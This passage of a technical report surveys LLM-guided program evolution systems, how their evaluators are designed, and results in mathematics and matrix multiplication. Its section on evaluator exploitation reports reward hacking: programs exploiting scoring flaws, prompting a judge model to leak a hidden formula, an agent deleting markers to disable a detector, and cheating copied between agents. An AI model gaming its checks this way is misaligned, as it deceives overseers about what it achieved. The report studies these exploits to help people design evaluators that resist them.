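### How ShinkaEvolve saves samples

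ShinkaEvolve's parent rule also considers how often the search has already used a program. Lange and colleagues give each program the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(s_i-m)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $m$ is the median score, $\lambda$ controls how strongly scores count, and $n_i$ is the number of children the program already has. The chance of selection is proportional to this weight. A program with a median score and no children has a weight of 0.5. However good the top program is, its weight is at most 0.1 once it has nine children, so the untried program is at least five times as likely to be the next parent. Lange and colleagues took inspiration for the rule from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions.

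ShinkaEvolve also screens out the near-copies that language models tend to write. Before running a new program, it turns the code into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and compares it with those of the other programs on the island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. In tests on circle packing, filtering by similarity helped a lot, and adding the judge helped only slightly. The filter saves evaluations, but not the model calls used to write the rejected programs.

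ShinkaEvolve also learns which language model to call. It treats this as a bandit problem, in which a player must divide a budget between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Its rule, based on a standard method called UCB1, favours models that have earned high rewards but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The reward for a new program with score $r$ is $\exp(\max(r-b,0))-1$, where $b$ is the higher of the parent's score and the initial program's. Before rescaling, an improvement of 1 over $b$ gives a reward of 1.7, an improvement of 2 gives 6.4, and no improvement gives 0. A model that occasionally makes a large jump can therefore earn more than one that makes steady small gains. How much this helps is unclear, because Lange and colleagues call the advantage over picking models at random significant in their text but slight in the graph's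 caption.

Besides the 150 samples for circle packing, ShinkaEvolve ran for 75 generations to design the agent for contest mathematics, 50 to improve programs for coding contests, and 30 to find the new loss function, which required training a small language model for each test. These numbers are low compared with AlphaEvolve's thousands, but the circle-packing result is hard to get reliably. When Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, gave ShinkaEvolve 100 rounds on the same problem, it averaged 2.622 over three runs with Gemini 3 Pro but only 2.464 with GPT-5, which is worse than the hand-made grid.

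Liu and colleagues also compared costs on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle between any three as large as possible. Passing a score of 0.031 took $7.60 of model calls with ShinkaEvolve, $15.40 with OpenEvolve, and less than $1 each with GEPA and EvoX, their own system.

### Searches that change their own strategy

All the rules so far contain settings that a person chooses before the run. EvoX evolves the rules too. Its search strategy is a short program that stores new programs, selects the parent, and selects other programs to include in the prompt as examples. It also sets whether the prompt asks for a small refinement, a redesign, or a change of any kind. The first strategy picks programs at random.

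EvoX checks progress over windows of a tenth of the budget, usually ten rounds. If the best score has barely risen within a window, GPT-5 writes a new strategy. The prompt includes earlier strategies, the progress made under each, and statistics about the current population, such as how often the search has reused the same parents. The archive stays intact when the strategy changes.

In one EvoX run, the task was to write a filter that smooths a noisy signal without delaying it too much. With parents chosen at random, the search stalled on simple moving averages. At round 20, EvoX switched to refining the best programs, which barely helped because these were moving averages too. At round 40, it began pairing parents that did well on one goal, such as smoothness, with examples that did well on another, such as low delay. This produced filters that combined two methods, and the largest gain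 of the run. EvoX later prompted for bold redesigns and then for small refinements. The final score was 34% higher than with random choice throughout.

Liu and colleagues compared EvoX with OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, using the same models and generally 100 rounds each. In the main results with GPT-5, EvoX had the best average on five of eight mathematical tasks and all six computer systems tasks. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5 out of 100, 34% above OpenEvolve's and 63% above ShinkaEvolve's.

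Some of these wins are fragile because the averages for the mathematical and systems tasks come from only three runs. On the signal task with GPT-5, EvoX averages 0.711 in the main results but 0.658 in the appendix, and GEPA's 0.689 falls between the two. The appendix also includes a baseline that always chooses programs at random. On a task about cutting the cost of cloud data transfers, this baseline's average cost with GPT-5 was 659, slightly lower than EvoX's 662 and far lower than ShinkaEvolve's 955.

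*AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its search at three levels. Within each island, it explores more when improvement slows. Between islands, a bandit rule gives more rounds to those that have recently made progress, measured as the gain divided by the best score on any island. Dividing by the island's own score instead would make a rise from 1 to 1.5 look more successful than one from 100 to 110. If every island stalls, the system starts a new one and has a language model study the failed attempts and suggest a different approach.

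Removing the model's suggestions from AdaEvolve lowered its average circle-packing score from 2.629 to 2.521, a larger drop than removing any other single part. In one run, the score reached 2.5414 by round 7, matching the hand-made grid, and then stopped rising. At round 15 the model suggested using a numerical optimizer, and one round later the score was 2.6095. OpenEvolve's developer had supplied much the same hint by hand.

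The evidence that adjusting the exploration rate helps is weaker. With the published formula and settings, a stalled island explores 70% of the time, and one that improved by 10% at every step would still explore about 65% of the time. The version without this adjustment explored 30% of the time, so its lower average of 2.591 may be due to less exploration rather than to the lack of adjustment.

On the same 172 programming problems, with 50 model calls each, AdaEvolve averaged 61.3, compared with 50.8 for OpenEvolve, 47.8 for ShinkaEvolve and 43.0 for GEPA. EvoX and AdaEvolve share a code repository and many of their baseline figures, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

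*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adapts how many programs the model writes in a single call. The number rises, up to seven, when an island's archive has stopped changing, and falls when every recent call has improved the archive. Writing several programs per call saves money because they share one prompt.

### Carrying lessons between runs

Most systems begin every task with an empty archive, and EvoX begins every run with the same random strategy. Yang and colleagues' TurboEvolve can start from programs from earlier runs. It sorts them into groups of similar code and gives each island one group, plus a few strong programs from the others. But old programs are of little use on a new problem.

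EvoMem, published in August 2026, instead carries ideas from one run to later ones. After a run, a language model extracts the ideas behind successful changes, typically about 100. A filter keeps roughly 13 ideas whose programs improved on their parents and rarely led to worse descendants. In later runs, the system adds up to three relevant ideas to each prompt. For example, a technique for spreading out points in the Heilbronn problem helped a later search arrange circles.

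*EvoMem* (Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the same search system without memory, and excluded ideas that came from the benchmark under test. Across nine benchmarks, memory raised final scores by 6.4% on average. Searches with memory also reached the memoryless version's final score 5.93 times as fast on average, measured by the number of programs evaluated.

The average speed-up exaggerates the benefit, because the results varied widely and slow runs hardly lower an average of ratios. If one run were nine times as fast and another nine times as slow, the average would be a speed-up of 4.6. In the worst case, a task involving GPU code, the search with memory needed 20 times as many evaluations as the baseline. The baseline was also weak on some tasks. On the 26-circle problem it averaged 2.42, and memory raised this to 2.56, still far below the record of 2.636.

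A separate test on packing 32 circles, with five runs per setting, gives better evidence that the content of the memory matters. The average score was 2.815 without memory, 2.822 with randomly chosen ideas and 2.934 with the full system, close to the best known value of 2.937. Generic advice, which contained no lessons from earlier runs, raised the average to 2.881, more than half of the full system's gain. In an audit by Volkov and colleagues, only about 4% of the retrieved ideas made it into the new program, compared with 0.25% of randomly chosen ones.

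## How programs are scored, and where scoring fails

An archive can favour good programs only if their scores are right. If a useless program gets a high score, the search builds on it. Getting the evaluator right takes much of the human effort in program evolution.

### What an evaluator has to provide

An evaluator has to work quickly and without a person, because a search may test thousands of programs. The score should also show partial progress. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, one of which asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but that number stays the same when two distant cylinders move until they almost touch. Georgiev and colleagues instead minimised

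$$\sum_{i<j} (2-d_{ij})^2$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the central axes of cylinders *i* and *j*. Two cylinders touch when this distance is exactly 2, so a total of zero is a solution. Small movements change the total, which shows the search whether it is getting closer. AlphaEvolve reduced it to about 10⁻²³ in two hours.

Finally, a program with a higher score has to be closer to what the user wants. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to cover an *n* × *n* grid with as few rectangles as possible, leaving exactly one cell uncovered in each row and column. The prompt called for a method that works for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only values of *n* that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for perfect squares, but its results for other sizes were erratic. The prompt influenced the programs the model wrote, but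 the search selected among them using only the evaluator's scores.

Many engineering tasks meet these conditions. A computer can measure how fast a routine runs and check whether its answers are correct, calculate how far a forecast was from past sales, or count how many programming tasks an agent completes. There is no reliable automatic test of whether an essay is good or a research direction is promising. A drug's effect on patients is measurable, but each test takes years. Training a large AI model takes months, so searches for better training methods use small training runs instead.

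Partial progress on a mathematical proof is hard to score. Software such as Lean can check a proof automatically, but it only accepts or rejects it, and a rejected proof may be one step or a hundred steps from working. AlphaEvolve is therefore suited to looking for an example that beats a known bound, but it is not designed to prove that no better example exists.

### Getting more from each test

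The usual way to save computing time is to test in stages. AlphaEvolve's users can arrange tests in order of difficulty, so that a program reaches the tests that use a lot of computing time only after doing well on those that use little.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used stages to test 80 coding agents, each written by an earlier agent. Each agent first attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real Python projects, to show whether it could still edit code. Agents that passed attempted 50 more. An agent went on to another 140 only if it had solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. Testing every agent on all 200 tasks would have taken 16,000 attempts. Testing in stages took at most 4,800, plus 140 for each agent that reached the last stage.

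An early cut-off rejects some good candidates. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, an agent had to solve at least five of the first ten tasks to move on. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks would have a 38% chance of solving fewer than five.

Evaluators can also save time by calculating less precisely. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast checker that rounds its numbers and a slower one that uses exact fractions. For another, they evaluated polynomials at a limited number of points during the search and checked the final ones at more points. Using a fast test during the search and a strict one at the end is sensible, but the fast test gives programs more errors to exploit along the way.

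Running tests in parallel saves time but not computation. On a problem about autocorrelations, Georgiev and colleagues found that searches with 20 parallel threads beat the previous record much sooner than searches with two, but needed more model calls in total. A likely reason is that a program written while others are still being tested can't build on their results.

An evaluator can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that extra metrics often improve the result even when the user cares about only one, perhaps because programs that do well by different standards give the model more varied examples. But combining metrics into one number requires care. When AlphaEvolve packed hexagons into a larger hexagon, its score was the size of the outer hexagon plus a penalty for overlaps. If the penalty had been too small, the search could have shrunk the outer hexagon by letting the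 inner ones overlap.

Some qualities, such as the simplicity of a program, are hard to measure with code. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade them and add the grade to the other scores. This widens the range of possible goals, but the score is then only as reliable as the model's judgement.

### Why the best score is usually too high

A packing of circles gets the same score every time, but an AI agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Selecting the agents with the highest scores favors those that got lucky, so their scores overstate their ability on average.

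Suppose a search produces 100 agents that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and measures each one on 90 independent trials. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation in a measured score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{90}} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5.3 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, at 50 + 2.5 × 5.3 ≈ 63%. The search appears to have gained 13 points, although no agent is better than any other. In a real search, agents share code and attempt the same tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the inflation is usually smaller.

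Noise in the scores also misdirects the search while it runs, because agents that score well by luck become parents more often than they should. Small improvements are hard to detect. Parent and child would each need about 5,000 trials for a real gain of two percentage points to equal two standard errors.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again. In the example, its expected score on 90 fresh trials is 50%. But if the researchers re-test the top ten agents and report the best new score, they can expect about 58%, because they have again picked the luckiest agent. The reported score needs to come from a test that wasn't used to choose the agent.

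Rerunning a program on the same tasks removes only some of the error in its score. The program may also have overfit to those tasks, and detecting this requires held-out tasks, which the search has never used. Measurements of this overfitting appear later in this report.

Zhang and colleagues' results on Polyglot show how large the combined effect can be. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the starting agent scored 14.0% and the best agent scored 38.0%. On the full benchmark, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The best agent's score fell by more than seven points, while the starting agent's barely changed, as expected for an agent that wasn't selected for its score. Some of the drop is probably due to luck, and some may be due to adaptation, since the agents planned their changes after reading logs of their attempts at the search tasks. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so even 30.7%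 may slightly overstate how well the best agent does on new tasks.

The staged test on SWE-bench has a related weakness, because its 200-task score includes the 60 tasks used to decide which agents advanced. If luck raised an agent's score on those 60 tasks by ten percentage points, it would still raise the final score by three.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each winner on the benchmark its search had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, which is good evidence of a real improvement. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of tasks compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

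### Programs that exploit their evaluators

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this in the first problem they tried, which asks for a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. A computer estimates an integral by sampling the function at a limited number of points, so the estimate can be far off if the function changes sharply between them. AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited these errors by producing very irregular functions, which were recognizable because their scores were impossibly high. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, a restriction that worked on similar problems, but they did not rerun this one.

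Another score had a geometric flaw. The task was to find how few triangles a network of points and links can have when it contains a given share of all possible links. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. AlphaEvolve had to rediscover it by proposing 100 networks, each of which gives one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area was better.

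A straight line between two points on an upward-bulging arc passes below the arc. A large network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, and one with two-thirds of the links can have as few as 22.2% of the possible triangles. On the line between these two points, a network with 60% of the links has 13.3% of the triangles, but the true minimum is about 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible, which gave an area smaller than the true minimum area.

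Georgiev and colleagues noticed the impossible area and replaced the straight lines with limits they could prove. A smaller share of links never requires more triangles, so they drew a horizontal line to the left of each point. Adding links raises the required share of triangles by at most three times the added share, so they drew a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The area under these lines is never smaller than the area under the true curve. With this score, the search converged on the correct answer.

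A language model inside an evaluator can also be exploited. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a language model that had access to the formula. Scoring one program took hundreds of questions, so only a very cheap model was affordable. The model was instructed never to reveal the function completely, but some phrasings led it to repeat the formula, and the best programs became good at triggering this. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the answers to yes or no, which stopped the leak, although the cheap model still got many answers wrong.

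In these cases the evolving programs could not alter the evaluator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could edit code that the scoring relied on. An experiment in the paper's appendix was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. A detector used markers in the agents' logs to find these claims. One agent raised its score by removing the markers, which disabled the detector without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues could trace this because the archive records every change to the code. A safer design keeps the detector and everything it depends on outside the code that agents can edit.

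Even if the evaluator's code is protected, a program can still get a false score because it controls the output being scored. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) describes a mathematician whose AlphaEvolve search produced a new type of list with its own definition of length. An evaluator that relies on that definition will get whatever number the program's code returns. Counting the items directly would prevent this.

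Researchers can block some exploits before a run. For example, rounding errors could make nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch very far away, so Georgiev and colleagues counted contacts only inside a cube with side length 100.

Known limits exposed the two geometric exploits, but a search for a new result may have no such limit to check against. An unexpected score can also be correct. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants satisfied an inequality, and asked AlphaEvolve to find counterexamples for all the others. It failed for some pairs because the researchers had overlooked one of the problem's conditions in their analysis. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities.

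### When one agent's cheat becomes another's example

An exploit that gets a high score spreads to other programs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating passes between AI agents. "Reward hacking" is a common name for what this report calls evaluator exploitation.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs or tamper with the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example with code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

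When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Through further experiments, Vaid traced this rise to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the file was in use, 94% of agents who saw cheating code marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

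Marking a cheat as rejected only partly deterred other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats broke the rule. When Vaid added a line to an accepted cheat saying that an audit had reversed the decision, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission. A cheat also shows other agents a method that passes, which would explain why many copied it even without approval.

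Behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna, so the headline percentages mostly reflect that model's behavior.

The archives used in program evolution have similar features. AlphaEvolve's prompt includes earlier programs with their scores, and a high score could work much like an "accepted" label. Selection would add to the problem, because a program that gets a top score by cheating becomes a parent more often than programs that don't cheat. A child also starts from its parent's code, so the cheat survives unless the model removes it, even if the model would never have written it.

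Vaid did not test an archive, however. Honest code could never pass all the tests in these experiments, whereas in most program evolution an honest improvement also raises the score. The agents wrote their own solutions instead of editing a parent, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore can't show how often an exploit would arise in an archive or how quickly it would take over.

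The evidence is mixed on whether cheating carries over to new problems. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Systems that carry written lessons between runs may therefore spread fewer cheats than systems that pass on code, but this is one experiment on a different kind of system. In larger networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

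A closer parallel to an archive is a library of knowledge shared by a group of AI agents that were proving theorems. According to the technology site tbreak, the group had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent's method of fooling the automatic grader spread through the library and helped clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by checking proofs and warning others, but they had no way to stop it.

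Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. It would also make sense to delete a known exploit and its descendants from an archive, since even with a low score the code remains available as an example. Vaid lists removing rejected cheats from the shared record as future work.

### Stating the goal

Bäuerle and colleagues studied how people arrive at a usable evaluator. For three months, they gave 11 academic mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve and to an assistant that turned a plain description of a problem into a starting program and an evaluator. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments, or roughly 16 a week each. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They typically did a series of short runs, each with a slightly different setup, followed by a run of several days.

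Much of this work went into reshaping scores. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. A member of the AlphaEvolve team thought the search was stuck because the score changed only when the number of cuts did, so an idea that came closer to a better solution scored no higher. The mathematician suggested giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. They settled on a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

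The system included two safeguards against bad evaluators. Users could run a small test of their setup before a full run, and a language model checked the setup for loopholes the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the check caught common mistakes, but exploits still appeared often during the searches. One user found that searches that seemed to be going well were often exploiting flaws in the evaluator. The programs could be over 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians mostly looked for exploits by examining pictures of the solutions and the shape of the score curve.

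Georgiev and colleagues report less effort, saying that preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. But they knew the system well, and they say they got better at instructing it with practice. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

The count of 2,300 experiments is only a rough guide to human effort, because Bäuerle and colleagues did not report how many hours the mathematicians spent, and some experiments explored new questions rather than repairing old ones. The participants also had no strict limits on computing, so they could easily try an idea and see what went wrong. Someone paying for each run would have to find more of the flaws in advance.

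## Results in mathematics and algorithm design

Mathematics suits program evolution because a computer can often check a candidate exactly. A new record is also good evidence of discovery, since a model can't have memorized a result that nobody had reached.

### Cap sets and bins

FunSearch's best-known result is a large cap set, a set of points with no three on a line. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* puts the search space in eight dimensions at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, which is too large to check every possibility.

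FunSearch evolved a function that gave a priority to each of the 6,561 points in eight dimensions, and a fixed skeleton repeatedly added the highest-priority point that didn't complete a line. The initial function gave every point the same priority. The best evolved function led to a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions. That function checked whether a point's entries at equal distances from the two ends were the same, and noticing this helped the researchers write out an explicit construction by hand.

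People contributed more to the result on the growth rate of cap sets. FunSearch first raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated four groups of three coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. This made the search space much smaller, so they could search in higher dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the total improvement closed about 0.4% of the gap between the two bounds.

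FunSearch also evolved rules for online bin packing, the task AgenticEvolve's agents later used for their experiments. The table shows the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. OR1 and OR4 are standard benchmarks, and item sizes in the other two sets come from a distribution similar to those in real scheduling problems.

| Test set | Best Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 (fewest items) | 5.81% | 5.30% |
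| OR4 (most items) | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The evolved rules put an item in the fullest bin only if it leaves almost no space there. Otherwise they usually choose an emptier bin, which avoids gaps too small for any later item. For the OR benchmarks, the search used only instances of OR1's size, yet its rule's advantage over Best Fit grew on larger ones. The comparison favours FunSearch, because it could adapt its rule to the distribution of item sizes, while Best Fit is general-purpose. Older genetic programming had also beaten Best Fit, using rules with a memory of earlier items.

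### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

The ordinary method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the result is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary ones, for a total of 49.

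Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives the general form of such a scheme:

$$AB = \sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s$$

Each $L_s(A)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $A$, and each $R_s(B)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $B$. The fixed matrix $P_s$ sets how much the product $L_s(A)R_s(B)$ adds to each entry of the result. The scheme uses $r$ multiplications, not counting multiplication by fixed weights.

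Finding a scheme is equivalent to decomposing a tensor, here a 16 × 16 × 16 array. The array has a 1 wherever the product of an entry of $A$ and an entry of $B$ contributes to an entry of $AB$, and a 0 elsewhere. Three lists of 16 numbers define a rank-one tensor, an array in which each entry is the product of one number from each list. A scheme with 48 multiplications is a set of 48 rank-one tensors that add up exactly to the original array, so the search has to find 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 numbers.

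AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for the numbers that define a matrix multiplication scheme. The starting program used standard gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers to reduce the error. Novikov and colleagues scored each version by the fewest multiplications it reached for several matrix sizes and by how many of its random starts reached that minimum. The evaluator rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the scheme, so any scheme that passed was exactly correct.

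One program, evolved through 15 mutations, added a penalty that gradually pulled the numbers towards integers and half-integers. It also started from smaller values, injected random noise and occasionally replaced some values at random. AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 multiplications whose coefficients include complex numbers. Anyone can check the scheme by multiplying it out.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists 54 matrix sizes in the full test of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes and matched it for 38. For some sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. In *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026), 400 gradient-based runs from random starting values found no scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. This result suggests that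 plain gradient descent rarely finds such a scheme, but the setup differed too much from AlphaEvolve's to measure what evolution added.

### The older methods with 48 multiplications

*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum, points out that Winograd published a method in 1968 that needs only 48 multiplications, and that Waksman needed only 46 in 1970. Winograd's method relies on this identity:

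$$(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) = a_1a_2 + a_1b_1 + b_2a_2 + b_2b_1$$

The middle two terms equal the $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$ needed for the matrix product if $b_2a_2 = a_2b_2$. The other two terms each involve only $A$ or only $B$, so the method computes them once and subtracts them wherever they occur. It uses eight multiplications for the rows of $A$, eight for the columns of $B$, and two for each of the 16 entries of the product, for a total of 48.

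Winograd's and Waksman's methods work only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter, as with ordinary numbers. Fast multiplication of large matrices splits them into blocks and applies the scheme to the blocks, then to smaller blocks inside those, and so on. The two methods fail here because the blocks are matrices, for which $b_2a_2$ and $a_2b_2$ generally differ. The tensor schemes work on blocks because they never swap the order. AlphaEvolve's is the first of these to use fewer than 49 multiplications outside arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47.

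AlphaEvolve's claim is therefore correct for recursive methods. The white paper states this condition in a footnote, and the post's objection that the main text suggests a broader claim is reasonable.

Applying the scheme recursively increases the saving. Strassen's method needs on the order of $n^{2.8074}$ multiplications for $n \times n$ matrices, and a 48-multiplication scheme needs on the order of $n^{2.7925}$. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which split five times, this is about 10% fewer multiplications. However, according to the post, AlphaEvolve's scheme uses 1,264 additions, compared with 318 in Strassen's before optimization and 132 after. Ordinary multiplication with efficient memory access is usually faster than either on real hardware.

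Mathematicians soon improved the 48-multiplication scheme. Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, used a symmetry of the problem to convert it into one with only rational coefficients. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the number of operations besides those multiplications to 204. Nobody has found a scheme with 47 multiplications for ordinary numbers, and the best proven lower bound is 34.

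Flip-graph searches, which use no language model, have made faster progress on other matrix sizes. They start from a correct scheme and move to others through small local changes. *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) matched AlphaEvolve's 96 multiplications for a 4 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 8 one, using only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 where AlphaEvolve had used complex numbers. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) combined such a search with a method for building large schemes from smaller ones, and improved on the catalogued results for 207 sizes. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used both approaches, starting its search from several of AlphaEvolve's schemes.

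### Two surveys of mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably optimal. These percentages are weak evidence of how AlphaEvolve would perform on a typical open problem, because most of the discoveries were on problems that the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested and helped to formulate.

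The improvements were mostly small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. Another listed improvement lowered a bound in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521, but this was not a record, since Georgiev and colleagues cite earlier work that had reached 0.32831. AlphaEvolve later reached 0.3216 using a formulation from that work, which is still higher than the 0.3102 that mathematicians had announced.

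Gómez-Serrano and Tao co-wrote the 67-problem study by Georgiev and colleagues, which also reports failures. Most of its experiments evolved search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, so a single model call could lead to millions of tests that each took little compute. In a second mode, the program had to produce a construction for any size *n*, and the evaluator tested the program on many sizes.

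In a quick experiment, the search mode raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 on the second autocorrelation inequality, the problem on which ImprovEvolve later set a record. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues responded by running AlphaEvolve for longer. It also found that gradient-based methods worked well, and after several more hours it reached 0.961, which showed that the first record had been far from the best achievable value.

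The second mode produced a general formula for Kakeya sets. These are sets of points, with coordinates counted modulo a prime *p*, that contain a line in every direction, and the aim is to make them small. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The previous bound had the same first two terms but a less precise remainder. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, proved the formula, and AlphaProof, another Google system, turned the proof into one that Lean could check. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the researchers checked it by hand.

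AlphaEvolve did worse on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, where the exact constant is known to be about 1.5675. Its search mode reached only 1.5080, and its general mode reached 1.5, or about 1.533 with hints from the literature. On another problem, AlphaEvolve found that a circle was a good solution but missed a family of ovals that do equally well. It solved several classical inequalities almost immediately, apparently because the model recognized them and reproduced known answers.

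Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### What the experts supplied

Experts sometimes helped by supplying a known construction. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. Mathematicians want the square of the set's size, divided by *n*, to be as small as possible. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 unaided, but it reached 2.6390 when Georgiev and colleagues supplied code for constructing Singer difference sets.

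A much smaller hint helped with Nikodym sets in a plane of $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime. In such a set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and small sets are again better. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of $q \log q$ points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result.

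In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets used complicated surfaces that were difficult to analyse with Deep Think. The researchers simplified the idea behind them by hand and added a probabilistic argument. The resulting construction was better than AlphaEvolve's and improved the best known bound.

### Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number $R(r,s)$ is the smallest $n$ for which every network of $n$ points contains either $r$ points that are all linked to one another or $s$ points with no links between them. For example, $R(3,3) = 6$. A network of $n$ points that avoids both patterns proves that $R(r,s)$ is at least $n+1$.

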